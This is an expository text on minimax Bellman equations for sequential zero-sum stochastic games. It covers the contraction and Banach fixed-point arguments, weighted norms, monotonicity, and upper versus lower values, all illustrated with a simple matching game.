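# Minimax Bellman equations for sequential zero-sum games: fixed points and equilibrium policies

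## Sequential games between a minimizer and a maximizer

In a sequential zero-sum game, one player, the minimizer, pays another, the maximizer, over many rounds. The minimizer wants the total payment to be low and the maximizer wants it to be high, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. Their choices in each round also affect the position from which they play the next, so a choice that keeps the current payment low can lead to higher payments later. Game theorists call these stochastic games or Markov games. Control engineers also study them, usually treating an unknown disturbance as the maximizer.

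The minimax Bellman equation is the central tool in both fields. It relates the cost of starting from one position to the costs of starting from the positions that may follow it.

### States, actions and costs

The state x is the position at the start of a round. In state x, the minimizer chooses an action u from a set U(x), and the maximizer chooses an action v from a set V(x). The stage cost g(x,u,v) is the amount the minimizer pays the maximizer in that round; if it is negative, the maximizer pays the minimizer. The transition probability p(y | x,u,v) is the probability that the next round starts in state y. Both quantities depend only on the current state and actions, so x must include anything from the past that still affects the future.

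Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, allows arbitrary sets of states and actions. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, and Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, mostly keep these sets finite. Both call the maximizer "player 1".

At the start of each round, both players know the state x. The minimizer picks u, and the maximizer sees u before picking v. The minimizer then incurs a loss of g(x,u,v), the next state is drawn at random, and both players learn it before the next round begins. Both players remember everything that has happened.

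Renault and Vrieze describe a different middle step, in which the players choose simultaneously and each learns the other's action only afterwards. A player in that position may want to randomize, which means choosing a probability distribution over actions and drawing an action from it. The same equation covers this case if u and v stand for the distributions instead of the actions.

Much of the theory uses a discount factor α, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost once for each round of delay. A cost of 1 counts as 1 now, as α in the next round and as α² in the round after that. With α = 0.9, a cost of 1 ten rounds ahead counts as about 0.35. Vrieze explains discounting in terms of interest. At a rate r per round, someone who owes 1 in the next round needs to set aside only 1/(1+r) today, so α = 1/(1+r).

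A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in each state. We write μ for the minimizer's policy and ν for the maximizer's. A stationary policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a history-dependent policy may use all past states and actions. Renault and Vrieze call a policy a Markov strategy if its action depends on the current state and the round number. The round number can matter when the game has a fixed end. In Renault's one-player example, the best plan for a long game moves back and forth between two states, then leaves for a third three or four rounds before the end, so no single policy is best for all long games. If the maximizer sees u before choosing, the maximizer's policy may also give a separate reply to each u.

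Once both players have fixed their policies, only chance remains, and the expected total cost from state x is

J_{μ,ν}(x) = E[ g(x₀,u₀,v₀) + α g(x₁,u₁,v₁) + α² g(x₂,u₂,v₂) + … ], with x₀ = x,

where E is the average over the chance moves. If no stage cost is larger than M in size, the total is at most M(1 + α + α² + …) = M/(1−α), for instance 10 when M = 1 and α = 0.9. Discounting thus keeps the total finite even though play never stops. Renault multiplies the whole sum by 1−α, which turns it into a weighted average of the stage costs and leaves everybody's best play unchanged.

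### Working backward from the last round

A very small game, the matching game, is enough to show the method. Each player picks 1 or 2. If the picks match, the minimizer pays 1 and the game continues to another round with probability 1/2. If they differ, the minimizer pays nothing and the game ends. The game has only one state besides the terminal state. There is no discounting (α = 1), since the chance of stopping already makes later rounds count for less.

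Suppose that the maximizer sees the minimizer's pick before choosing, and that at most one round remains. The maximizer copies whatever the minimizer picks, and the minimizer loses 1. The value of the one-round game is therefore 1.

Now suppose that up to two rounds remain. If the maximizer copies the minimizer's pick, the maximizer receives 1 immediately and, with probability 1/2, the game continues to a last round, which has value 1 by the one-round calculation. Copying therefore yields 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.5, while picking the other number yields 0 and ends the game, so the maximizer copies. Both of the minimizer's picks lead to the same result, so the value of the two-round game is 1.5.

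The second calculation did not go through the possible courses of the last round again. One number, the one-round value, stood in for all of them. The general method, backward induction, does this in every state. Let Jₖ(x) be the value of the game that starts in x with k rounds left, and set J₀(x) = 0, since a game with no rounds left costs nothing. With one round left only the stage cost counts:

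J₁(x) = min over u of max over v of g(x,u,v).

With two rounds left, a pair of actions costs g(x,u,v) now and sends the game to some state y, where one round remains and good play costs J₁(y):

J₂(x) = min over u of max over v of [ g(x,u,v) + α Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) J₁(y) ].

The step from k rounds to k+1 is the same, with Jₖ in place of J₁.

The formula needs a proof because the players of a (k+1)-round game might have better strategies than treating the first round and the rest separately. Renault's proof rules this out by showing what each player can guarantee. Let w be the right-hand side of the formula in state x. The minimizer can choose the best u in the one-round problem and then play the remaining k rounds optimally, which keeps the average cost at or below w whatever the maximizer does. The maximizer can answer each u with the v that maximizes the cost in the one-round problem and then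 play the rest optimally, which keeps the average cost at or above w. Together, these guarantees show that w is the value.

Backward induction takes far less work than enumerating plans. In a game with 10 states, 20 rounds, and two actions for each player in each state, even a minimizer's plan that uses only the state and the round number involves 200 choices between two actions, so there are 2²⁰⁰ such plans, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Backward induction evaluates four pairs of actions for each state in each round, for a total of 800 evaluations.

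### The operator T and the equation

The expression in square brackets has a name of its own. For any function J that assigns a number to each state, let

H(x,u,v,J) = g(x,u,v) + α Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) J(y).

This is the stage cost plus the expected discounted cost of the next state, if J gives the costs of the states correctly. The Bellman operator T takes a function J and returns a new function TJ:

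(TJ)(x) = inf over u in U(x) of sup over v in V(x) of H(x,u,v,J).

Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* describes such an operator as follows: the players play the game once, then add the number that the function assigns to the new state. In this notation, backward induction is Jₖ₊₁ = T Jₖ, starting from J₀ = 0. In the matching game, H is 1 + J/2 if the picks match and 0 if they differ, where J is the number assigned to the one live state. When J ≥ −2, the maximizer prefers to match, so TJ = 1 + J/2. The first three iterates are therefore 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

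Bertsekas takes H as given and doesn't specify how it is built. H can be the sum of a stage cost and a discounted future cost, but it can also represent problems without chance moves or problems with a risk-averse decision maker. Nearly all the results that follow in this line of theory use a few properties of H rather than its exact form.

The definition of T has an infimum and a supremum where the earlier formulas had a minimum and a maximum. The infimum of a set of costs is the largest number that none of them falls below. If one of the costs equals that number, it is also the minimum. Suppose that the minimizer may pick any u strictly between 0 and 1 and incurs cost u. The infimum is 0, but no choice attains it, because a smaller u is always available. Similarly, the supremum is the smallest number that none of the costs exceeds, and it is the maximum if one of the costs equals it. With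 finitely many actions, the infimum is always a minimum and the supremum a maximum. With infinitely many, a game may have a definite value that no policy achieves exactly. The minimizer must then settle for an ε-optimal policy, one whose guarantee is within a small ε of the value.

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) makes the same point about processes that never end. One has to write "Sup" first and may replace it with "Max" only after showing that some decision attains the supremum. Bertsekas writes min and max when describing algorithms, under the stated assumption that the optimum exists.

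What happens if the game has no last round? Backward induction then has nowhere to start. The finite games still suggest an answer. In a discounted game, one more round at the far end of a k-round game can change the value by at most αᵏM, which soon becomes negligible. If the functions Jₖ settle down to some function J*, then Jₖ and Jₖ₊₁ are nearly the same for large k, and the recursion Jₖ₊₁ = T Jₖ turns into

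J*(x) = inf over u in U(x) of sup over v in V(x) of H(x,u,v,J*), for every state x,

or J* = TJ* for short. This is the minimax Bellman equation, and a function that solves it is a fixed point of T, because T leaves it unchanged. In the matching game the equation is J = 1 + J/2. Its solution is 2, the number to which 1, 1.5 and 1.75 are climbing.

Letting the game run forever simplifies the analysis. Bellman called the process with unboundedly many stages "fictitious" and considered it for mathematical convenience, since a single function replaces a sequence of them. The round number also no longer matters, because a player who faces the same state in round 3 and in round 300 has the same future ahead both times. This gives some reason to expect that a stationary policy is enough.

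### Where the equation came from

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the games and the equation together. In each of finitely many positions, the players choose actions simultaneously, one pays the other, and the game either stops or moves to another position. Shapley required a positive probability of stopping in every position for every pair of actions. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game.

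The stopping probability keeps the expected total payment finite, as α does in a discounted game. If s is the smallest stopping probability and M the largest absolute payment, the game reaches round two with probability at most 1−s, round three with probability at most (1−s)², and so on. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, adds these up and bounds the expected total by M/s. For the matching game, s = 1/2 and M = 1, so the bound is 2. To express a discounted game in Shapley's model, we multiply each transition probability by α, let the game stop with the remaining probability 1−α, and drop the discounting. Vrieze also describes the reverse translation, which turns a stopping game into a discounted game whose interest rate may vary with the state and the actions.

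Von Neumann had proved that a game with a finite table of payments has a value if the players may randomize. The German reviewer of *Stochastic Games* observed that this theorem did not apply directly to Shapley's games, because there is no limit on how long a single play may last. Shapley proved that the values of the game from its different positions are the only solution of a system of equations, one for each position. Each equation sets the value of a position equal to the value of a one-round table game, whose entries are the immediate payment plus the expected value of the next position. Shapley also showed that both players have optimal stationary policies.

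Bellman presented dynamic programming, his theory of multistage decisions, to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, a month before Shapley's paper appeared. Most of the theory concerns a single decision maker. It is based on the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the later ones must be optimal for the state it led to. Bellman included one example with an opponent, the "game of survival", in which two players with limited money play the same matrix game repeatedly until one of them is ruined. The state is how much money each player has. Bellman wrote a max-min equation for the probability that a given player is ruined, and referred readers to Shapley for further developments. Neither of the two bounds above applies to this game, because it has no discounting and no built-in chance of stopping.

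Hoffman and Karp, in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), dropped the requirement that play end. Control theorists reached the equation by a different route. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973), Bertsekas and Rhodes considered a controller who knows only which sets the unknown quantities lie in, not their probabilities. They turned this into a sequential minimax problem, with nature as the maximizer, and proposed dynamic programming as the general way to solve it.

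### What needs proof

The step from the finite games to the equation J* = TJ* was a guess about a limit, and it can fail. In a game with one state, one action for each player, a stage cost of 1, no discounting and no stopping, the equation becomes J = 1 + J, which has no solution. So the existence of a solution needs proof, and the proof has to use discounting, stopping or some substitute for them.

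If the stage cost in that game is changed to 0, the equation becomes J = J, and every number solves it, so uniqueness also needs proof. A solution may also differ from the value of the game. For example, 7 solves this equation, but the total cost is always 0. The equation only relates one round to the next, whereas the value is the lowest total cost that the minimizer can guarantee over the whole game against every policy of the maximizer, including history-dependent ones. Showing that the solution equals the value therefore requires a proof about the game, beyond the algebra of the equation.

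The last claim concerns the policies. Given J*, the minimizer can look in each state x for an action u that minimizes the supremum of H(x,u,v,J*) over v, and use it whenever that state occurs. The maximizer can look for a v that maximizes H(x,u,v,J*) in reply to u. These choices are optimal in a game that ends after one round, with the remaining payoff given by J*. The actual game continues, so one must show that repeating these choices forever still guarantees the value against any strategy the opponent uses.

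## Why the equation has one solution and why it is the game's value

In a discounted game, T brings any two different functions closer together. The equation therefore can't have two solutions, because T would leave both unchanged and so couldn't bring them closer. Applying T repeatedly, from any starting function, converges to the solution. This reasoning is only about functions, so showing that the players can guarantee the solution's values requires a separate argument about play.

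### The distance between two functions

The distance between J and J′ is the largest gap between them in any state:

‖J − J′‖ = sup over x of |J(x) − J′(x)|.

This way of measuring size is called the sup-norm. If J assigns the costs 4 and 7 to two states and J′ assigns 5 and 4, the gaps are 1 and 3, so the distance between J and J′ is the larger gap, 3. The distance between any two bounded functions is finite, and B(X) is the set of all bounded functions on the states. If no stage cost exceeds M in size, T turns every bounded function into a bounded function, because no value of TJ exceeds M + α‖J‖ in size.

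T is a contraction if there is a single factor below 1 such that, for every pair of functions J and J′, ‖TJ − TJ′‖ is at most that factor times ‖J − J′‖. Bringing each pair closer together without such a factor does not guarantee a fixed point. For example, the map t ↦ t + 1/(1+t) on t ≥ 0 brings any two distinct numbers closer together but has no fixed point, because it always increases t.

### Why T shrinks distances

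It is easiest to start with players who have already fixed their policies. For a policy μ of the minimizer and a policy ν of the maximizer, Bertsekas defines the policy operator T_{μ,ν} by

(T_{μ,ν}J)(x) = H(x, μ(x), ν(x), J).

It is the Bellman operator without the infimum and the supremum. In a discounted game, applying it to J and J′ and subtracting gives

(T_{μ,ν}J)(x) − (T_{μ,ν}J′)(x) = α Σ_y p(y | x, μ(x), ν(x)) [J(y) − J′(y)].

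The stage cost cancels, leaving α times a weighted average of gaps, none of which is larger than d = ‖J − J′‖. So T_{μ,ν} is a contraction with factor α for every μ and ν. In the abstract model, Bertsekas assumes this property with the same α for all pairs of policies and derives the rest from it.

T itself is less obvious, because the best action against J may be a poor one against J′. Since μ(x) and ν(x) can be any available actions, the bound for the policy operators amounts to

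H(x,u,v,J) ≤ H(x,u,v,J′) + αd for all x, u and v.

Fix x and u. For each v, the left side is at most the supremum of H(x,u,v,J′) over v, plus αd. The supremum of the left side therefore obeys the same limit:

sup over v of H(x,u,v,J) ≤ sup over v of H(x,u,v,J′) + αd.

This holds for every u. The infimum of the left side over u is no larger than the left side at any particular u, so it is no larger than the right side at any u, and hence no larger than the infimum of the right side:

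(TJ)(x) ≤ (TJ′)(x) + αd.

The argument treats J and J′ alike, so we may exchange them:

(TJ′)(x) ≤ (TJ)(x) + αd.

Together the two inequalities put (TJ)(x) and (TJ′)(x) within αd of each other in every state, which means

‖TJ − TJ′‖ ≤ α‖J − J′‖.

A small table of costs illustrates the step that involves the infimum and the supremum. The minimizer picks a row, and the maximizer sees it and picks an entry from it. If the rows are (3, 1) and (2, 3.2), the minimizer picks the first row and the cost is 3. If every entry then changes by 0.5, some up and some down, to give (3.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.7), the minimizer switches to the second row and the cost is 2.7. The cost changes by only 0.3, less than the entries did, even though the minimizer switches rows.

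Shapley's original proof has the same structure. In Kalogiannis's presentation, it starts from the fact that the values of two tables of the same shape differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. This holds even when the players randomize, because an expected cost is a weighted average of entries and so differs between the tables by no more than that largest difference. In Shapley's games, the probabilities of moving on to another position add up to at most 1−s, where s is the smallest stopping probability, so the factor is 1−s instead of α.

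The proof does not require the action sets to be finite or the infimum to be attained. The operator with the supremum over v outside the infimum over u is a contraction for the same reason, but its fixed point may be a different function.

### Banach's theorem

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space (one with no missing limits) has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any start. This fixed point is the equation's solution. *Optimal variance-reduced stochastic approximation in Banach spaces* (Mou, Khamaru and colleagues, 2022) lists differential and integral equations among the other subjects that rely on contractions to show that solutions exist and are unique.

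The proof is short, and Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, gives it for a general contraction. Start from any bounded J₀ and let Jₖ₊₁ = T Jₖ. Let D be the length of the first step, ‖J₁ − J₀‖. The second step is at most αD long, the third at most α²D, and so on. All the steps after the k-th together cover a distance of at most

αᵏD + αᵏ⁺¹D + αᵏ⁺²D + … = αᵏD/(1−α).

In each state x, the numbers J₀(x), J₁(x), J₂(x), … therefore form a Cauchy sequence, which converges to some number J*(x) because the real numbers are complete. The same bound holds in every state, so J* is bounded and the distance from Jₖ to J* goes to 0.

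To see that T leaves J* unchanged, go from TJ* to J* by way of Jₖ₊₁, which is T Jₖ:

‖TJ* − J*‖ ≤ ‖TJ* − TJₖ‖ + ‖Jₖ₊₁ − J*‖ ≤ α‖J* − Jₖ‖ + ‖Jₖ₊₁ − J*‖.

Both terms on the right go to 0 as k grows, and the left side doesn't depend on k, so it must be 0. If J′ is also a fixed point, then ‖J* − J′‖ = ‖TJ* − TJ′‖ ≤ α‖J* − J′‖, which is possible only if J′ = J*.

The argument needs completeness because a contraction on an incomplete space may have no fixed point. For example, the map from t to t/2 + 1/t is a contraction with factor 1/2 on the rational numbers that are at least 1, and it maps this set into itself. Its iterates converge to √2, which is irrational, so the map has no fixed point in the set.

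The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only within B(X). Suppose that no payments are made, the state rises from x to x+1 in each round whatever the players do, and α = 0.9. The equation is then J(x) = 0.9 J(x+1). Its only bounded solution is the function that is 0 everywhere, but every nonzero multiple of (10/9)ˣ also solves it. These solutions are unbounded, so they are outside B(X) and do not contradict the theorem.

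### The error after k iterations

Each application of T multiplies the distance to J* by at most α, since J* itself stays put. After k applications,

‖TᵏJ − J*‖ ≤ αᵏ‖J − J*‖.

If the iteration starts from the zero function, the initial error is the size of J*, which is at most M/(1−α). With M = 1 and α = 0.9, the error after k iterations is at most 10 · 0.9ᵏ, so 66 iterations bring it below 0.01. With α = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 917 iterations, partly because the factor is closer to 1 and partly because J* can be ten times as large.

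The matching game gives a case where everything can be checked by hand. There TJ is the larger of 1 + J/2 (for copying) and 0 (for picking the other number), so T is a contraction with factor 1/2, and J* = 2. Starting from 0, the iterates and the bound are:

| k | Tᵏ0 | Distance to J* = 2 | Bound 2 · (1/2)ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

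The bound is exact in every row because the maximizer copies at every step, so T halves the distance each time. From other starting points, the distance can fall below the bound. If J = −6, copying yields 1 − 3 = −2, so the maximizer chooses the other number, and TJ = 0. The distance to 2 falls from 8 to 2 in one step, while the bound is 4.

A practical difficulty is that ‖J − J*‖ involves the unknown J*. The length of a single step can replace it. Going from J to J* by way of TJ,

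‖J − J*‖ ≤ ‖J − TJ‖ + ‖TJ − J*‖ ≤ ‖J − TJ‖ + α‖J − J*‖,

and solving for the distance gives ‖J − J*‖ ≤ ‖TJ − J‖/(1−α). The error of TJ is at most α times that. Anyone who has computed J and TJ can evaluate this bound. In the matching game, the step from 1.5 to 1.75 has length 0.25, which puts J* within 0.5 of 1.5 and within 0.25 of 1.75. For α close to 1 the division by 1−α matters a great deal. With α = 0.99, a step of length 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1.

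### Costs that grow without limit

The sup-norm fails when the costs have no common bound. Let the state x be 0, 1, 2, and so on, let every round cost x, and let the maximizer choose in each round whether the state stays the same or rises by 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The maximizer raises the state every time, and the total is

x + 0.9(x+1) + 0.81(x+2) + … = 10x + 90.

This is finite in each state but has no upper bound across all states, so it isn't in B(X) and the theorem as stated above doesn't cover it.

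The remedy is to measure a gap relative to a positive weight ξ(x) that is larger in states where larger costs are normal. The weighted sup-norm is

‖J‖ = sup over x of |J(x)|/ξ(x),

and B(X) now stands for the functions for which this is finite. Bertsekas shows in the book that this space is complete as well, so Banach's theorem applies to it. The only thing to recalculate is the factor. In state y the gap between J and J′ is at most ‖J − J′‖ξ(y), so the gap between H(x,u,v,J) and H(x,u,v,J′) is at most

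α‖J − J′‖ Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) ξ(y).

Dividing by ξ(x) shows that T_{μ,ν} shrinks the weighted distance by the factor

β = the largest value of α Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) ξ(y)/ξ(x) over all x, u and v,

provided that β is below 1. In other words, the discounting has to outpace the growth of the weight from one round to the next. The step from T_{μ,ν} to T is the same as before, with β‖J − J′‖ξ(x) in place of αd.

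For the rising state, take ξ(x) = x + 19. The next state is at most x+1, so the ratio is at most 0.9(x+20)/(x+19). This bound is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.9 · 20/19, about 0.947. The stage cost is also less than the weight, so T keeps functions inside the space. The equation therefore has exactly one solution that grows no faster than a multiple of x + 19, and it is 10x + 90.

The 19 in the weight x + 19 is a choice. With x + 9, the factor at x = 0 would be exactly 1 and the proof would fail, while x + 99 would give a factor of about 0.909. A larger constant gives a smaller factor but a larger weight, so the same weighted error allows a larger error in actual cost. Starting from the zero function, the error in state 0 after k iterations is at most 190 · 0.947ᵏ with x + 19 and 990 · 0.909ᵏ with x + 99. The bound from x + 19 is tighter for the first 40 iterations.

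If the state could double in each round from x = 1 and the round still cost x, no weight would help, because the discounted costs would be 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, which add up to infinity.

*Zero-Sum Semi-Markov Games with State-Action-Dependent Discount Factors* (2021) studies a game whose rounds can last for random lengths of time. It proves that both the minimax operator and the operator for a fixed pair of policies are contractions in a weighted norm, then applies Banach's theorem to each.

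Weights can also help when costs are bounded but not discounted. Suppose play always goes from state A to state B and then stops. T is not a contraction in the ordinary sup-norm, since a change in J(B) produces an equal change in (TJ)(A). With the weights ξ(A) = 2 and ξ(B) = 1, the same change counts half as much in A, so T is a contraction with factor 1/2. Bertsekas notes that suitable weights exist for every finite undiscounted game in which play reaches the terminal state with probability one under all pairs of policies.

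We can also analyze such a game several rounds at a time. If Tᵐ (T applied m times) is a contraction, it has exactly one fixed point J*. Applying T to both sides of J* = TᵐJ* shows that TJ* is also a fixed point of Tᵐ. Since Tᵐ has only one, TJ* = J*. In the example with A and B, T² sends every function to the same result, so its contraction factor is 0.

### From the fixed point to the value

So far we have treated J* only as a solution of the equation. To show that J*(x) is also the value of the game starting from x, suppose again that the maximizer sees u before choosing v. It is enough to show that, for every ε > 0, the minimizer can keep the expected total cost from x at or below J*(x) + ε, and the maximizer can keep it at or above J*(x) − ε.

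Take the minimizer first. By the definition of the infimum, there is an action μ(x) in each state with

sup over v of H(x, μ(x), v, J*) ≤ J*(x) + δ, where δ = (1−α)ε.

The minimizer uses μ(x) whenever state x occurs. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this means choosing to within 0.01 of the infimum each time. Suppose that round t begins in state xₜ. Whatever v the maximizer picks, the stage cost gₜ of that round satisfies

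gₜ ≤ J*(xₜ) − α E[J*(xₜ₊₁)] + δ,

where E averages over the chance move in the round. Now multiply this inequality by αᵗ, take the average over everything that happened earlier, and add up rounds 0 to k−1. The term with J*(x₁) appears once with a minus sign, from round 0, and once with a plus sign, from round 1. The two cancel, as do the corresponding terms for later rounds, leaving

E[g₀ + αg₁ + … + αᵏ⁻¹gₖ₋₁] ≤ J*(x) − αᵏE[J*(xₖ)] + δ(1 + α + … + αᵏ⁻¹).

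As k grows, the middle term on the right goes to 0 because J* is bounded. The last term is never more than δ/(1−α), which equals ε. The expected total cost is therefore at most J*(x) + ε.

We assumed nothing about the maximizer's policy. The inequality for round t holds for every v, including one that depends on the whole history, the round number or a coin toss. The maximizer therefore gains nothing by remembering past rounds, even though this minimizer uses only the current state.

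The maximizer's guarantee works in the same way. Because J*(x) is the infimum over u of the supremum over v, for every u there is a v such that H(x,u,v,J*) is at least J*(x) − δ. The maximizer sees u and picks such a v. The inequalities above then hold in the other direction with −δ in place of +δ, so the expected total is at least J*(x) − ε, even if the minimizer's policy depends on the history.

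This second half requires that the maximizer see u before choosing v. If the players choose simultaneously, the maximizer needs a single v that is good enough against every u. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a v exists when the players have finitely many actions and may randomize.

In the matching game, J* can also be used to calculate how much each mistake lowers the maximizer's expected total. Copying yields 1 + ½ · 2 = 2, exactly J*, so a maximizer who always copies receives 2 on average. If the maximizer instead copies twice and picks the other number in round three, that pick yields 0, which is 2 less than J*. The game reaches round three with probability 1/4, so the mistake lowers the expected total by 0.5, to 1.5. Adding up the expected payments directly also gives 1 + ½ = 1.5.

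Some solutions of a Bellman equation are not values because the term αᵏE[J*(xₖ)] does not go to 0. In the free game with the rising state, the function (10/9)ˣ solves the equation, but after k rounds the term is 0.9ᵏ · (10/9)ˣ⁺ᵏ = (10/9)ˣ, the same as at the start. For the solution J = 7 of the one-state game with no costs and no discounting, the term stays at 7. Each of these solutions includes a cost that is always postponed and never incurred. If the solution is bounded and costs are discounted, the term goes to 0, which rules out such cases. The term also goes to 0 with a weighted norm, since αᵏE[ξ(xₖ)] is at most βᵏξ(x).

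Shapley reaches the same conclusion using finite games. The function Tᵏ0 gives the values of the game that stops after k rounds. In Kalogiannis's presentation of the argument, play after round k can change the expected total by at most (1−s)ᵏM/s, because the game has probably ended by then. For the matching game, this bound is 2 · (1/2)ᵏ, or about 0.002 after ten rounds. As k grows, the values of the finite games converge to J* and the bound goes to 0, so J* is the value of the unlimited game.

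To show that the policies are optimal, Shapley used a modified game that stops after a fixed round and adds the expected J* of the next position to the final payoff. In this game, playing the one-round optimum every round secures exactly J*. The original game differs only after the fixed round, and moving that round later makes the difference in expected payoff arbitrarily small.

*Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) also separates these two arguments, for a game in which the functions J are defined on probability distributions over states. It first proves continuity and contraction, then establishes the recursions for finitely many rounds, and finally identifies the fixed point with the value of the infinite game. One form of the game has two operators, each with its own fixed point, and the last step shows which value each fixed point equals.

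### What monotonicity adds

The proof by adding up rounds used the monotonicity of T as well as contraction. It carried a bound on the cost back from round t+1 to round t, which is valid only because a higher cost in the next state can never lower the cost in the current one. Formally, if J(y) ≤ J′(y) in every state y, then H(x,u,v,J) ≤ H(x,u,v,J′) for all x, u and v. This holds in a discounted game because H multiplies J by α and by probabilities, none of which is negative. T is also monotone because raising every H cannot lower the supremum over v or the infimum over u.

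In the abstract model, where H need not be a stage cost plus a future cost, there may be no payments to add up. Bertsekas instead folds the maximizer into the operator. For a fixed minimizer policy μ, let

(T̄_μJ)(x) = sup over v of H(x, μ(x), v, J).

This mapping is also a contraction with factor α, and its fixed point J_μ is the cost of μ against a worst-case response. We still need to check whether any μ has a cost below J*.

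The proof that none does takes two lines. Since T uses the best u in each state and μ may not, J* = TJ* ≤ T̄_μJ*. Monotonicity lets us apply T̄_μ to both sides, which gives T̄_μJ* ≤ T̄_μ²J*, and so on up to

J* ≤ T̄_μJ* ≤ T̄_μ²J* ≤ T̄_μ³J* ≤ …

This sequence converges to J_μ by Banach's theorem, so J* ≤ J_μ. Bertsekas's book extends the argument to policies that change from round to round.

Without monotonicity, contraction does not guarantee that the fixed point is the game's value. Bertsekas gives an example with two states, two actions in each state, and no real opponent. In state 1, the first action costs −0.9 J(2) and the second costs −1 + 0.9 J(1). In state 2, the first action costs 0 and the second costs 20. All the policy operators are contractions with factor α = 0.9, and the fixed point of T is J*(1) = −10 and J*(2) = 0. Yet the policy that takes the first action in state 1 and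 the second in state 2 has cost −0.9 · 20 = −18 in state 1, which is lower than J*(1).

The problem comes from the minus sign in front of J(2). Because of it, a high cost in state 2 lowers the cost in state 1, but T always picks the lower-cost action in state 2. The policy that takes the second action in state 1 and the first in state 2 does have cost −10, but that is not the lowest cost available.

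In 1967, Denardo separated contraction from monotonicity in a general theory of dynamic programming. Contraction guarantees a unique solution, and with monotonicity that solution is the optimal return. The theory also settled some questions about decision rules that depend on the past. Shapley's work on games had already made contraction arguments prominent, but Denardo started from the properties themselves. Because the theory used the ordinary sup-norm, it left out some undiscounted problems that terminate, which Bertsekas later covered with a weighted norm.

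David Blackwell's conditions, from 1965, use monotonicity to prove contraction. They require that T be monotone and that adding a constant c ≥ 0 to J raise TJ by at most αc. In a discounted game the second condition is immediate, because an extra cost of c in every next state adds exactly αc to every H. Contraction then follows quickly. If d is the distance between J and J′, then J ≤ J′ + d, so

TJ ≤ T(J′ + d) ≤ TJ′ + αd,

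and exchanging J and J′ gives the other half. The proof for semi-Markov games in *Zero-Sum Semi-Markov Games with State-Action-Dependent Discount Factors* works this way, with a multiple of the weight function in place of the constant. Bertsekas shows that a weighted form of Blackwell's conditions on the policy operators is equivalent to monotonicity and contraction together.

Monotonicity also gives one-sided bounds on the value that can be checked without solving the equation. If TJ ≤ J in every state, applying T repeatedly gives J ≥ TJ ≥ T²J ≥ …, which converges to J*, so J is an upper bound on the value. Likewise, if TJ ≥ J in every state, J is a lower bound. In the matching game, T sends 3 to 2.5 and 1 to 1.5, so the value lies between 1 and 3. The upper bound still holds approximately if its condition is slightly violated. If TJ exceeds J by at most c in every state, the value exceeds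 J by at most c/(1−α).

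## When it matters who moves first

In the previous section, the maximizer sees the minimizer's action before choosing. If the minimizer sees the maximizer's action instead, the Bellman equation changes, and its solution may change too. In Shapley's games the players choose simultaneously, but the games still have a single value because the players may randomize.

### Upper and lower values

In a single round with cost f(u,v), the minimizer chooses u and the maximizer chooses v. If the maximizer sees u before choosing v, the round has the upper value, inf over u of sup over v of f(u,v); if the minimizer sees v before choosing u, it has the lower value, sup over v of inf over u of f(u,v).

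The lower value never exceeds the upper value. For any particular u′ and v′,

inf over u of f(u,v′) ≤ f(u′,v′) ≤ sup over v of f(u′,v).

The left side is therefore at most the right side for every choice of u′ and v′, so the largest left side is at most the smallest right side. In the game, this means moving second can't hurt, because the second player can always ignore the first player's move.

For a sequential game, the two orders lead to two Bellman operators. One is T. The other, which we write T⁻, has the supremum on the outside:

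(T⁻J)(x) = sup over v of inf over u of H(x,u,v,J).

In a discounted game, T⁻ is a contraction with factor α for the same reason as T, so it has exactly one bounded fixed point, J⁻. The argument that J* is the value also works with the players exchanged. So J*(x) is the upper value of the game from state x, where the maximizer moves second in every round, and J⁻(x) is the lower value, where the minimizer moves second.

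Since T⁻J* ≤ TJ* = J*, monotonicity gives J⁻ ≤ J*. The two functions are equal exactly when T⁻J* = J*. If T⁻J* = J*, then J* is a fixed point of T⁻, and J⁻ is the only such fixed point, so J⁻ = J*. Conversely, if J⁻ = J*, then T⁻J* = J* because J⁻ is a fixed point of T⁻. To show that a long game has a single value, it is therefore enough to check that swapping the order of moves does not change the value of one round in any state, with J* as the cost of later rounds.

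If swapping who moves first changes the value of the game, the error bound from the previous section limits the change. When TJ* and T⁻J* differ by at most c in every state, J* and J⁻ differ by at most c/(1−α). With α = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 in one round can grow to at most 1 over the whole game.

### The matching game in secret

In the matching game, the maximizer receives a payoff of 1 for a match, and the game then continues with probability 1/2. The upper value is 2 because a maximizer who moves second can copy the minimizer's every pick.

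When the minimizer moves second, it picks the other number and ends the game with a payoff of 0. The lower value is therefore 0, which is the only fixed point of the operator T⁻J = min(1 + J/2, 0).

Now suppose that both players pick in secret and may randomize. If J is the cost of continuing, a match costs a = 1 + J/2 in total. Let the minimizer pick 1 with probability p. The expected cost is pa if the maximizer picks 1 and (1−p)a if the maximizer picks 2. The minimizer wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens at p = 1/2, where both are a/2. The maximizer can likewise guarantee a/2 by picking each number with probability 1/2. The equation is therefore

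J = (1 + J/2)/2,

and its solution is 2/3.

| Who sees the other's pick | Equation for J ≥ −2 | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| The maximizer | J = 1 + J/2 | 2 |
| Nobody; both mix | J = (1 + J/2)/2 | 2/3 |
| The minimizer | J = 0 | 0 |

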